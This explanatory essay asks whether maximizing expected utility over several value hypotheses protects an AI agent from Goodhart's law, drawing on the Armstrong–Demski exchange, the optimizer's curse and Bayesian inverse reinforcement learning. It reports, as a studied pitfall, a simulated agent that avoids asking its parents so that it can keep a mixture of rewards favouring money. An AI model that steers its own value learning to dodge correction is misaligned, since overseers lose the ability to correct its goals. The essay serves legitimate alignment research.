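# Maximizing expected utility over a mixture of value hypotheses: when it avoids Goodhart's law and when it is another proxy

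## Goodhart's law and uncertainty about values

Maximizing expected utility over value hypotheses is a decision rule for an agent that does not know what is valuable. The agent assigns a probability to each of several accounts of what people want, then takes the option with the highest probability-weighted average score. AI safety researchers became interested in the rule because nobody can write down human values exactly, and a capable system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may do great damage. Some think that an honest average over the accounts removes much of this danger, while others reply that the average is itself a slightly wrong goal. The researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski argued the opposing cases in posts from 2018 to 2021.

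An automated gardener has 100 beds to plant. It is 60% sure that the owners want vegetables and 40% sure that they want flowers, and it cannot find out more. Should it plant only vegetables, because the owners more likely want those, or some of each? And if the owners actually want a lawn for their children, does it help them that the gardener weighed vegetables against flowers?

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If the owners want only vegetables, their utility function could give one point per vegetable bed. Doubling every number or adding five to each doesn't change any choice. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by their probabilities. If there are 100 beds, and the owners want only vegetables with probability 0.6 and only flowers with probability 0.4, planting vegetables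 in every bed has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60. Flowers in every bed have an expected utility of 40, and half of each has 50, so a gardener who maximizes expected utility plants only vegetables.

The true utility, if there is one, is the function that ranks outcomes by how much they really matter to the people concerned. A value hypothesis is a candidate for the true utility, and the agent assigns it a probability. The gardener has two such hypotheses, that the owners want vegetables and that they want flowers. The agent's value prior is its set of probabilities before it takes some piece of evidence into account, here 60% for vegetables and 40% for flowers, and its value posterior is the set of probabilities afterwards. Suppose the gardener sees the owners buy a vase, which flower lovers are three times as likely to do as vegetable lovers. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability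 by how likely the evidence is under that hypothesis and then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives one third for vegetables and two thirds for flowers. The approach is called Bayesian because it uses this rule.

A proxy is a function that an agent optimizes in place of the true utility because it is easier to state or measure. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citations for good research. A proxy can go wrong by leaving out some of the things that matter, by combining them badly (say, with equal weights because nobody knows the right ones), or by tracking something else that is only correlated with the real aim. Neth grants that proxies are useful to act on when the true value is too complicated to measure. The gardener's mixture utility is a weighted average, 0.6 points per vegetable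 bed plus 0.4 points per flower bed. It also differs from the owners' true utility, unless they happen to want exactly that blend.

Optimization pressure is how hard and how widely an agent searches for options that score highly. A gardener that picks the best of three sketches applies little, while one that considers every possible use of the plot, including digging up the terrace to make room for more beds, applies a lot.

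### Goodhart's law and its two forms

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Neth gives the example of a university department that uses its number of publications as a proxy for success in research. At first, more papers mean more research. But time is limited, and the department soon publishes many variations of the same paper. The number of publications keeps rising while the research gets worse.

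Armstrong's *The reverse Goodhart problem* separates two claims that people often conflate under the name Goodhart's law. The trivial form is that maximizing a proxy yields no more true utility than maximizing true utility itself, which holds by definition for every pair of functions. The harmful form, which does not hold by definition, is that as an agent maximizes the proxy harder, true utility first grows more slowly than the proxy and eventually falls.

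A small model of Neth's shows the difference. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty, neither below zero, and let the true utility be x + y. Limited resources restrict the possible combinations to those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best of these has x and y both at about 3.32, for a true utility of about 6.64. Now let the proxy be x alone, because beauty is hard to measure. The proxy's maximum is at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true utility is only 4.25, well short of 6.64, as the trivial form of Goodhart's law implies. Whether the agent also ends worse off than it began depends on its starting point. An agent that starts at x = y = 3, with a true utility of 6, ends worse off, while one that starts at x = y = 2, with a true utility of 4, ends slightly better off. Even in the second case, an agent that raises x first and cuts y only when it must will pass through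 x = 4, y = 2, where true utility is 6, so it would have done better to stop there.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) provides evidence that this pattern is common in practice. It studies systems that learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and reports that the fall past a critical point often occurs across a wide range of environments and reward functions. Some proxies may not cause it.

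Armstrong shows that many such proxies exist. Let P be the proxy and T a true utility that suffers from the harmful form of Goodhart's law, and define T′ = 2P − T. In ordinary circumstances, where P and T agree, T′ equals both. Where T falls below P, T′ exceeds P by the same amount. Armstrong's October 2019 post *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory, where P counts straight pieces of metal and T counts real nails. While the factory makes 100 pieces and all of them are nails, P, T and T′ all equal 100. If a powerful optimizer then makes a million pieces of metal and no nails, T is zero and T′ is two million, a very good outcome for someone whose true utility is T′.

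Nobody wants twice the metal minus the nails, but Armstrong's point is that this is a fact about people. The proxy is the same in both cases, and T′ is hardly more complicated to define than T. In his less contrived example, someone cares about everyone's total welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. If the two measures agree over the ordinary range, pushing the proxy to extremes raises total welfare faster than the proxy itself. So anyone who expects the harmful form of Goodhart's law is using some knowledge of the true utility.

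Several commenters on the post thought this too clever, since T′ contains P by construction and the two will unsurprisingly rise together. People normally choose a proxy only because it correlated with the goal in the past, and a strong optimizer moves the world far from past conditions, where nothing maintains that correlation. This is a good account of why we should expect the harmful form by default, and it answers the suggestion that proxies might as easily err in our favour. But the account also depends on knowing how people pick proxies and what optimizers do to the world, so it does not make the harmful form a tautology. An agent could in principle have that knowledge and act on it.

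### The exchange between Armstrong and Demski

Armstrong's case for averaging starts from a difference between the AI problem and the one economists study. A company's owners know roughly what they want from a manager, but success is hard to measure, so they reward the share price. They cannot give the manager a richer, vaguer goal instead, because he has his own interests and a complicated goal gives him more room to misbehave. Armstrong argues that with an AI system, the hard part is defining the goal, and the system pursues whatever function its designers give it. The designers can therefore give it their best guess along with a description of how unsure they are.

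Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) was the first in this exchange to argue that expected utility maximization, which many proposals against Goodhart's law give up, "can work fine" if the designers account for all their uncertainty and knowledge. In its toy model, an agent knows five things that people care about, and knows that they also care about 100 of a further 1,000, but not which 100. If the agent maximizes only the five, it neglects everything else. It spreads its efforts when its utility function also covers the unknown 100, and does so much more evenly once the function reflects how badly people would take the loss of any one thing they value. Armstrong acknowledged that the model assumes someone can come up with the list of 1,000.

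Armstrong made a stronger claim on 3 April 2019, in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*. An agent told not to do one particular thing will do the nearest thing that the ban does not cover. For example, a robot penalised for running over a baby steers round the baby and crushes the vases. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the penalty as an example of what people value, and to infer that other objects may matter as well. He also wants it to notice that people habitually underestimate how much they have left out, and to correct for this. If designers account properly for all their uncertainty, he concluded, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". When Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, questioned him, he described the last part of the post as more aspirational than worked out. Dai worried that an agent whose goal stays blurred for ever might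 spend vast resources on things that people turn out not to value. Armstrong was willing to accept some such loss to avoid a disaster.

Demski replied on 3 June 2019 with *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, in which he also withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes at least the "regressional" kind of Goodhart failure, one of four kinds he distinguishes (the others are extremal, causal and adversarial). His main thesis is that if a function that is nearly but not quite right is dangerous to optimize, then the average of many such functions is another function of the same sort, and it is unclear why it should be any safer. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimization pressure before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree and expects it to fail about as badly under enough pressure.

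Demski grants that Armstrong is right in one case. If the true utility were a draw from the agent's probability distribution, and the distribution covered everything that could count as evidence, maximizing expected utility would be the best possible policy and no kind of Goodhart failure would remain. But the agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, and Demski doubts that any distribution it could hold would be that good. A weaker assumption, realizability, requires only that the truth be among the agent's hypotheses. Many Bayesian guarantees depend on it, but he finds it doubtful for human values, where there may be no true utility function to include. In the comments on his post, he says he is not claiming that maximizing expected utility is wrong, only that the case for it is unclear and ought to be clear.

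Armstrong replied the same day and conceded that realizability is necessary. He hoped to guarantee it by defining the right utility function as whatever a specified process constructs from human preferences, so that the correct answer would be among the candidates by definition. He also thought Demski's worst cases were too pessimistic because they treat value as roughly proportional to resources. Both ended up agreeing that extra information about human values can reduce Goodhart failures, but they were unsure whether it can eliminate them.

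By 19 December 2019 Armstrong had turned "account for all our uncertainty" into a list. *When Goodharting is optimal* gives four conditions under which, in his view, people need not unduly fear Goodhart effects:

- The agent averages over its value hypotheses and does not simply bet on the most probable one.
- A function that captures what people ideally want is among the hypotheses, and its complexity does not cost it probability.
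- The agent has put the rival functions on comparable scales, a step called normalization.
- If what people want shows diminishing returns, so that each further unit of a good thing adds less than the one before, the hypotheses include this explicitly.

Armstrong thought the second condition was the hardest to ensure, and it is close to the assumption Demski had singled out six months earlier. Their remaining disagreement is therefore about whether designers can meet the conditions in practice, and how badly things go if they nearly do. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the analysis concerns an agent that can learn nothing more about the true reward. An agent that could still learn would almost always do worse by committing to the average now. Armstrong agreed. Demski had expected that even an inquisitive agent would eventually run out of questions worth asking, and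 would then optimize whatever mixture remained as hard as it could.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, which Armstrong published on 16 July 2021, defends maximizing the weighted average of the hypotheses' scores against the more cautious rule of maximizing the lowest score that any hypothesis gives. He argues that any good reason for caution can be built into the utility functions or their weights, where the agent can trade it off against other gains. But he now states without qualification that Goodhart's law remains a problem if the hypotheses leave out a variable that matters. For example, an AI system whose target includes only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness, however its designers combine the two. For such cases, he hoped that a separate line of research would help, on systems that add new variables to their goals as their power and knowledge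 grow.

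## How averaging value hypotheses produces one utility function

Demski's objection starts from algebra that Armstrong also accepts. An agent that is unsure what matters can score an option under each value hypothesis and then average the scores. It gets the same number if it first averages the hypotheses into a single utility function and then scores the option with that function.

Write U₁, …, Uₙ for the value hypotheses and p₁, …, pₙ for their probabilities, which add up to 1. Let q(o | a) be the probability that option a leads to outcome o. If hypothesis Uᵢ is the true one, the expected utility of a is

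EUᵢ(a) = Σₒ q(o | a) · Uᵢ(o).

The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it weights each of these numbers by pᵢ and adds them:

Σᵢ pᵢ · EUᵢ(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · Σₒ q(o | a) · Uᵢ(o).

The order of addition makes no difference to a finite sum, so the agent can collect everything that concerns one outcome:

Σᵢ pᵢ · EUᵢ(a) = Σₒ q(o | a) · [Σᵢ pᵢ · Uᵢ(o)].

The expression in square brackets is the mixture utility, M(o), which depends only on the outcome. The right-hand side is the expected utility of a for an agent whose only goal is M. This step assumes that the probabilities pᵢ stay the same whatever the agent does or sees, and that the chances q(o | a) do not depend on which hypothesis is true.

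Suppose an agent buys fruit for a household. It is 60% sure that the household values only apples, at one point each, and 40% sure that it values only pears, at one point each. A shop sells a sealed crate that holds either 10 apples or 2 apples and 6 pears, with equal probability. If the household values apples, the crate is worth 6 points on average, and if it values pears, 3 points. Weighting these averages by the agent's probabilities gives 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8. The mixture utility is 0.6 points per apple plus 0.4 per pear, so the two possible contents are worth 6 and 3.6 points, and their average is again 4.8.

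None of the households the agent considers possible has this mixture as its utility function. Someone with the mixture as a goal would be willing to swap two apples for three pears. A household that values only apples would refuse, and one that values only pears would give up all its apples for a single pear. An agent that was certain the household valued apples at 0.6 and pears at 0.4 would maximize the same mixture, so in a one-off choice it would buy the same crate as the uncertain agent. The uncertain agent's doubt affects that choice only through the average.

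The idea is older than the Goodhart dispute. Boutilier (2003) describes making decisions from a distribution over a user's utility functions as maximizing "expected expected utility", and warns that the decisions depend on how each function is scaled. Scoring each pear as two points instead of one would describe the pear household's tastes equally well, but would make the agent favour pears.

### Averaging and betting on the most probable hypothesis

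A simpler rule is to find the most probable hypothesis and act as if it were certain. Suppose the shop offers three open crates.

| Crate | Score if only apples count | Score if only pears count | Mixture utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 pears | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 8 apples and 8 pears | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent that acts only on the most probable hypothesis buys the 10 apples and has a 40% chance of bringing home nothing of value. An agent that averages buys the mixed crate and gets 8 points either way. If the shop runs out of mixed crates, both agents buy apples, unless the pear crate holds 20 pears. In that case the averaging agent buys the pears, because their mixture utility is 8 even though the pear hypothesis is less probable.

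Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a person's goal from their behaviour. Researchers describe the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the world, and look for a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir pointed out that behaviour is seldom enough to identify the reward function. In their example, an action leads by chance to one of three states, and a high reward in any one of them would explain why an expert keeps choosing that action. They therefore use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each candidate reward function given the observed actions, assuming that an expert is more likely to take an action the better it is in the long run under the expert's reward function.

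Ramachandran and Amir then proved the identity for policies. How often a policy visits each state depends on the policy and on how the world works, not on the reward function. A policy's long-run value is the sum, over states, of expected visits times reward, with later visits counting for less. Averaging that sum over candidate reward functions therefore only replaces each state's reward with its average. So the best policy for the mean reward function also has the highest expected value under uncertainty, and an agent can solve one ordinary planning problem in place of a much harder one. Their proof covered a finite table of states. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapted it to more general settings and showed that any policy that is optimal for the mean is optimal under the uncertainty there too.

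Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 work also gives some support for using the mean rather than the most probable candidate. An earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell returns the most probable reward function under one particular prior, provided the expert behaves optimally and the algorithm is given the expert's whole policy. Ramachandran and Amir argue that this function is a poor summary when the posterior has several separate peaks, as it typically does in these problems. On random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated experts that were good but imperfect, their method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than the earlier algorithm's, and acting on them lost less reward. The two methods also used different priors, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of averaging. In addition, the candidates included every possible assignment of rewards to the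 known states, within fixed bounds, and no one can guarantee that a set of candidates for human values would be as complete.

### When the errors cancel

Averaging can also change nothing at all. Armstrong showed this in *All I know is Goodhart*, before he went on to the nail factory. Let P be a proxy, T the true utility and W = T − P the error. The agent knows P but has only a probability distribution over W. Suppose the distribution is symmetric, so that every possible error W is exactly as probable as its opposite, −W. The mixture utility is then

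M = P + (average of W) = P,

because each error cancels its opposite. The agent maximizes the proxy as single-mindedly as it would have done with no doubts about it.

In the fruit example, let the proxy be the number of apples. The household may also like pears, so the true utility is apples plus pears, or it may hate them, so the true utility is apples minus pears. If the two hypotheses are equally probable, the mixture utility is the number of apples. This remains true if each pear is worth either plus or minus 1,000 points. An agent choosing between 10 apples and 11 apples with 100 pears takes the second option, because the pears have an expected value of zero and the extra apple adds one point. It does this even though it thinks there is an even chance that the pears will lower the household's utility by 100,000 points.

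The result holds whenever the average error is zero or the same for every outcome, even if the errors are not symmetric, because one large error in one direction can offset many small ones in the other. So advising designers simply to make the agent more uncertain does not help. Spreading probability over a wider range of functions changes the agent's choices only if it shifts the average for some outcomes more than others, and the agent must have some reason to expect errors in one direction.

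One commenter on the post asked how an agent that knows only the proxy could estimate the distribution of the proxy's errors. It probably could not without knowing more about the true utility, and it would have no more reason to expect any given error than the opposite one. Armstrong replied that expecting the harmful form of Goodhart's law is itself such knowledge, and that it breaks this symmetry.

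### What learning does to the mixture

The identity gives a fixed function of outcomes only if the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose the fruit buyer can call the household and ask which fruit it likes, but the call costs enough that the buyer can then afford only 9 fruits instead of 10. Buying apples without asking gives an expected 6 points, while asking first and buying what the household likes gives 9 points whatever the answer, so the buyer should ask.

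An agent that had frozen its mixture at 0.6 points per apple and 0.4 per pear would see no reason to call the household. It would value the 9 apples it might buy after the call at 5.4 points and the 9 pears at 3.6, for a weighted average of 4.68. Even if the household called first and asked for pears, the agent would still buy apples.

An agent that learns also maximizes a single function, but a function of a different kind. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define it over complete histories, where a history is the whole sequence of what the agent did and observed. The value of a history h is

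R*(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R(h),

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions R, and P(R | h) is the probability that the agent gives to R once it has been through h. In the fruit example, nine pears after the household has asked for pears score 9, and nine pears after it has asked for apples score 0. No function of the fruit alone can reproduce that. The philosopher Daniel Dewey had proposed an agent of this type in 2011, with a pool of possible utility functions whose probabilities depend on its history of interaction, as LessWrong's *Value learning* recounts.

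If the agent's actions cannot steer what it learns, its current mixture equals the probability-weighted average of the utility functions it might hold after learning. Before the telephone call, the buyer expects to end up with the apple function with probability 0.6 and the pear function with probability 0.4, and the average of those is the mixture it already holds. The answer will change the mixture, but the expected change before the call is zero.

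Averaging value hypotheses breaks down when the agent can influence which hypothesis it ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a child who is choosing a career and gives equal probability to two reward functions until it asks a parent. Reaching a pile of money is worth 10 points under the banker function, and reaching a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function. Each move loses 0.1 points under both. In one version of the simulation, both parents would answer "doctor", so an agent that asks ends up with the doctor function and scores little. An agent that does not ask keeps the equal mixture, which values going for the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The trained agent avoided its parents and went straight for the money. It scored −0.1 by the doctor function, while an agent that treated what its mother would have said as already settled went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.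 The agent that went for the money was correctly maximizing an average over value hypotheses, but the designers had made the weights depend on whether it chose to ask. The remedy is to make the probabilities depend only on facts that the agent cannot alter, such as what the mother would say if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly lack this property.

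Learning may also change the functions themselves. Good's theorem of 1967 holds that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a counterpart for agents that refine their own values, and find that pausing to do so has strictly positive expected utility under quite general conditions. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, and at first each sees only two options, sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so they can share it in a way that suits both. Adjusting the weights on "share" and "fight" would not have revealed this option. An agent that fixes its list of value hypotheses at the start and only adjusts their probabilities misses such gains.

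Demski's objection still holds because it concerns an agent with no questions left worth asking, whose mixture is fixed from then on. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, he argues that every agent must reach that point, since the incentive to investigate cannot justify unlimited use of resources, such as spending a whole galaxy's worth on ever finer details of human preferences.

### Is the mixture just another proxy?

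Demski calls his argument from averaging a loose intuition, and the identity supports only part of it. The identity shows that the mixture is a single function, but not that this function is wrong. The true utility, if there is one, is also a single function, and maximizing it is harmless by definition.

Demski mentions another way to get a single function, which is to raise each hypothesis's score to the power of its probability and multiply the results. If the fruit buyer could divide ten fruits as it liked, it would then maximize apples^0.6 × pears^0.4. This product is zero if either fruit is missing, so the buyer would get some of each, six apples and four pears. With the average, it would buy ten apples. Demski says the product probably has problems too, but it shows that his complaint is about which function the agent ends up with.

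Inspecting the individual hypotheses also doesn't show whether their average is wrong. If the household values apples at 0.6 and pears at 0.4, the average is exactly right even though both of the agent's hypotheses are false. The average is wrong if the household wants only apples, although one hypothesis is then exactly right.

A wrong average may do no harm when the agent has few options, but it can do harm when the agent has more. Suppose a household wants only apples, and its agent, which uses the usual mixture, must choose between 10 apples and a crate of 8 apples and 1 pear. The mixture utilities are 6 and 5.2, so the agent buys the 10 apples and the household loses nothing. The agent then searches more widely and finds a crate of 9 apples and 6 pears, with a mixture utility of 7.8. It buys that instead, and the household gets one apple fewer. After searching further, it finds 20 pears,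 with a mixture utility of 8, and the household gets nothing it wants. The wider range of options caused these losses, since the mixture and the true utility stayed the same throughout.

The loss has a simple anatomy. Call the outcome that is best for the household t and the outcome that the agent picks m. Then

T(t) − T(m) = [T(t) − M(t)] + [M(t) − M(m)] + [M(m) − T(m)].

The middle term is never positive, because the agent picked m to maximize mixture utility. Any loss comes from the mixture undervaluing the best outcome or overvaluing the chosen one. With the 20 pears, the terms are 4, −2 and 8, which add up to the 10 apples forgone. The mixture's errors about other outcomes don't add to the loss.

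So Demski needs a further premise, that the mixture is badly wrong about the outcomes to which hard optimization leads. In the same comments, he argues that hypotheses that survive learning will tend to agree about plans like those people have already judged and disagree about strange ones. There are many more strange plans, so the plan with the highest average is likely to be one of them, and any hypotheses that score it very low are outweighed. Another commenter answered that a single plausible hypothesis with a very low score for the plan would pull the average down and give the agent a reason to check with people first. That reply works if some hypothesis does score the plan low enough to outweigh the others' gains. Demski's premise is plausible, but it depends on which functions the agent has and how it weights them, and it does not follow from the algebra.

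A loss for one household is also weak evidence that the agent chose badly. The agent may have to buy the same crate for 100 such households without knowing which ones want only apples. If 60 of them do, 20 pears each will bring 800 points in total and 10 apples each will bring 600. If 90 of them do, the pears will bring 200 points and the apples 900, so an agent that chooses pears has made a mistake in its probabilities.

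## What a correct prior over values guarantees

An agent with the right probabilities gets, on average, what it expects. Suppose the fruit buyer with 100 households can now buy only crates of 10 apples or crates of 10 pears. Sixty households want only apples and forty want only pears, but the buyer cannot tell which are which. It buys apples for everyone and predicts an average of 6 points per household. Sixty households get 10 points and forty get none, so the average is 6, as predicted. Pears for everyone would have averaged 4.

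The same holds for any list of value hypotheses, any set of options and any evidence, as long as the true utility is drawn from the distribution the agent uses.

### Why the highest posterior mean does not disappoint

The proof below follows *AISC team report*, which a team at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published in 2023. Let V be the true utility function, a random draw from a distribution φ, and let D be the agent's evidence about it, such as a record of what people have chosen. The agent knows φ. For each option a it computes the posterior mean

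f(D, a) = E[V(a) | D],

which is the average utility of a under the value posterior. The agent then picks the option with the highest posterior mean; call it â. This is the mixture utility again, with the posterior probabilities as weights.

The proof needs only the law of iterated expectations, which is the fact that an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. For example, the average height in a school is the weighted average of the class averages. In the proof, each group contains all the cases in which the agent sees the same evidence.

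Within a group, â is always the same option, because the agent chooses it from D alone. The average true utility of â within the group is therefore f(D, â), by the definition of f. Averaging over the groups gives

E[V(â)] = E[ E[V(â) | D] ] = E[f(D, â)].

The left-hand side is what the agent gets on average and the right-hand side is what it predicted, so the two agree.

No other rule has a higher expected value. Let b be any other way of choosing an option from the evidence. The same steps give E[V(b)] = E[f(D, b)]. For every D, f(D, b) is at most f(D, â), because â has the highest posterior mean. Therefore E[V(b)] ≤ E[V(â)].

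The predictions are also right on average at every level. Across all the occasions when the agent predicts 6 points, whatever its evidence, the true value averages 6. Someone who knew only the prediction could not improve it by raising or lowering it. The proof holds for any number of options, however strange, so more optimization pressure does no harm. This is what the AI Safety Camp team mean when they write that Bayes beats Goodhart.

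### Why the highest raw score does

An agent that maximizes a raw proxy score has no such protection, even if the proxy is accurate on average. Suppose a household's true score for any crate is 4 or 8 points, with equal probability. A questionnaire reports a score that is 2 points too high or 2 points too low, also with equal probability. The questionnaire is unbiased because its errors average zero for any given crate.

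The buyer looks at the readings for two crates and takes the crate with the higher one. The higher reading averages 7.5 points, but that crate's true score averages only 6.75. A buyer who applies Bayes' rule predicts 8 from a reading of 10, which only a true score of 8 can produce, and 4 from a reading of 2, which only a true score of 4 can produce. A reading of 6 is equally likely to come from either, so this buyer predicts 6. This buyer chooses the same crate as the first buyer, but its predictions for the chosen crate average 6.75, matching the average true score.

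The two buyers choose differently when some readings are more reliable than others. Suppose the first crate's reading of 10 comes from the questionnaire above, and a second crate's reading of 12 comes from a hastier one, also unbiased, whose error is equally likely to be −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8. A reading of 12 fits true scores of 4 and 8 equally well, so the second crate is worth 6 on average and the first is worth 8. The buyer who maximizes the raw reading wrongly picks the second crate.

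*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed Bayesian methods as the remedy. In one of its examples, every option has a true value of zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten, so the average disappointment grows with the number of options.

A short proof of the general case appears in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let U be the proxy, A the option with the highest proxy score and t the option that is truly best. Then U(A) ≥ U(t) and V(A) ≤ V(t), so

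U(A) − V(A) ≥ U(t) − V(t).

The right-hand side averages zero because the proxy is unbiased, so on average the proxy overstates the true score of the option it selects, or at best matches it. Unbiased means that, for a given true score, the proxy's average reading equals that score. Choosing between options requires the reverse, the average true score for a given reading, and getting from one to the other requires a prior. The damage from using the raw proxy depends on the distribution of its errors, and according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) it can become actively harmful when large errors are common enough.

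Acting on the most probable hypothesis alone carries a similar risk. For models of the world, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) argues that a decision maker who keeps only the best-fitting model discards the remaining uncertainty and is prone to disappointment.

### What a correct prior does not promise

The forty households that wanted pears got nothing, even though the buyer's prior was exactly right. The theorem is about averages, so it allows a loss of any size in one case if gains in other cases make up for it. The AI Safety Camp team acknowledge that the selected option may perform poorly, but call it the best the agent could have selected with its knowledge.

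This matters more for human values than for fruit. The buyer serves many households, so its good and bad guesses offset one another. An AI system that acts on behalf of humanity may face only one true utility function. Its prediction would still be correct as an expectation, but there would be no other cases to offset an error.

The theorem's guarantee also fails if the distribution is wrong. Suppose only 30 of the 100 households want apples while the buyer still believes that 60 do. The buyer expects 6 points from apples and gets 3, when pears would have brought 7. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports the same weakness in simulated experiments. Bayesian estimates were optimal when the prior matched the process that generated the data. They got worse as the average true effect moved away from the prior's mean, while taking each estimate at face value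 worked better and better. Ben-Haim raises this difficulty by asking his students where they get the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's remedy.

### Three readings of "correct"

The proof requires what the AI Safety Camp team call the ideal belief distribution. An agent reaches it by Bayesian updating from a well-specified prior, and it contains everything the agent knows, explicitly or implicitly. In the simplest case, the world samples from this distribution, as when someone rolls a die and the agent knows the odds. For other cases, the team say they are still philosophically confused about what makes a distribution ideal and whether each situation has only one.

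In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski separates three possible meanings of the claim that an agent has the right distribution over utility functions. One is that the true utility function is objectively drawn from that distribution. He grants Armstrong this case, and the proof then applies unchanged. A buyer with an accurate survey of its 100 households comes close to this, but nobody has a population of possible human values from which ours were drawn.

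On another reading, the distribution records exactly how unsure someone is. The averages in the proof are then taken over that person's beliefs, so the proof shows only that no option looks better to them and that they do not expect to be disappointed. This still supports maximizing, because choosing anything else would mean choosing what they expect to be worse. But their predictions could come out too high year after year, and an observer could notice this. Demski also doubts that the distribution inside an AI system would match anyone's precise beliefs, or that people have such precise beliefs.

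Designers can realistically hope only for a distribution that is "good enough", and the proof does not cover that case. It uses φ both as the distribution the agent averages over and as the distribution the true utility is drawn from. If the two differ even slightly, the average true utility given the evidence need not equal f(D, â). Demski argues that a broad prior, which gives some probability to every function anyone finds plausible, is not a sufficient safeguard, because a function can have a respectable probability and still lose everything when the agent optimizes the whole mixture.

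Demski suggests also requiring calibration, meaning that no systematic correction would improve the agent's estimates. If options scored above 0.99 turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner would notice, lower their scores and move on to options scored at 0.989. An ordinary Bayesian agent need not do this, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the agent started with. But calibration comes from experience, so, as Demski notes, it offers little help with extreme scores that the learner has rarely encountered.

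Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, worked out how much calibration a decision maker needs before it can act on forecasts as if they were true. Full calibration is enough, but the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of quantities being forecast. They prove that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, also suffices for a decision maker who wants the best worst-case outcome. Roughly, the forecasts must be right on average over the occasions that lead to each choice. Whatever the truth is, an agent that trusts such forecasts gets what it predicted, and no other rule can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be exactly true. With weaker guarantees, the best rule is more cautious. In tests on two datasets, a cautious rule of this kind did better than trusting the forecasts when conditions changed in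 ways that preserved its guarantee, and only slightly worse when conditions stayed the same.

Their theorem carries over to values if we treat the true utility of each option as the quantity to forecast. An agent would then not need a correct prior, but someone would have to check its forecasts against true utilities. The buyer can do this for fruit by asking the household afterwards, but it isn't possible for an outcome that no one has experienced.

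### Realizability and Armstrong's reply

Realizability is a weaker condition than a correct prior, because it can hold even when the true hypothesis has too low a probability. It still limits how long the agent can go on predicting people's behaviour badly. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a thousand. The agent's probability for any sequence of evidence is a weighted sum of the probabilities under each hypothesis, so it is always at least a thousandth of the probability under the true one, however long the sequence. Realizability does not ensure that the agent identifies the true values, since two utility functions that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative odds forever.

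Without realizability, even this limit no longer holds. Demski notes that beliefs may then never settle, but swing back and forth as inconsistent evidence arrives. If there is no true utility function, he finds it unclear how to even ask how well the agent is doing.

Recent work on assistance games shows how much the theory depends on these assumptions. An assistance game is a formal model in which a machine and a person share a reward function that only the person knows. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the usual assumption that both players know the distribution from which the person's goal is drawn, so the machine's prior is correct by assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes a weaker assumption. The person's preferences can change from round to round in any order fixed in advance, and no one needs to know their probabilities,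 but they must all come from a finite set, which amounts to realizability.

Armstrong hoped that his process for constructing the right utility function would guarantee realizability. The process begins with "normative assumptions", which are rules for inferring people's values from observations of them. Once these are fixed, the set of candidate utility functions only has to be large enough for the designers to be confident that they have missed nothing. He added that the agent need not foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognize one as a problem when it came up.

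Demski accepted that a constructive definition justifies a kind of realizability, though he said he had not fully absorbed the idea. He still expected a more robust process from designers who assume that the truth is missing from their list of hypotheses. They could use fewer hypotheses, and their assumption would be closer to the facts, since people do not exactly have utility functions. The definition guarantees that the process's answer is on the list, but whether people would endorse that answer depends on the normative assumptions, which spreading probability over the candidates cannot correct. The theorem also requires the answer to have the right probability, and being on the list does not ensure that.

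One commenter on Demski's post proposed a weaker requirement. The list of hypotheses could omit people's actual preferences, as long as every plan people would veto is unacceptable under at least one hypothesis on the list. But maximizing a probability-weighted average can still select a plan that is unacceptable under one of the hypotheses.

### Maximizing under an estimated belief

The AI Safety Camp team conclude that in practice an agent will maximize average utility under some estimate φ̃ rather than the ideal distribution φ. Priors are hard to specify, and exact updating can take more computation than is available. The team also argue that the best options usually lie away from the region where designers have plenty of data about true value, so the agent relies on its prior where no one can check it.

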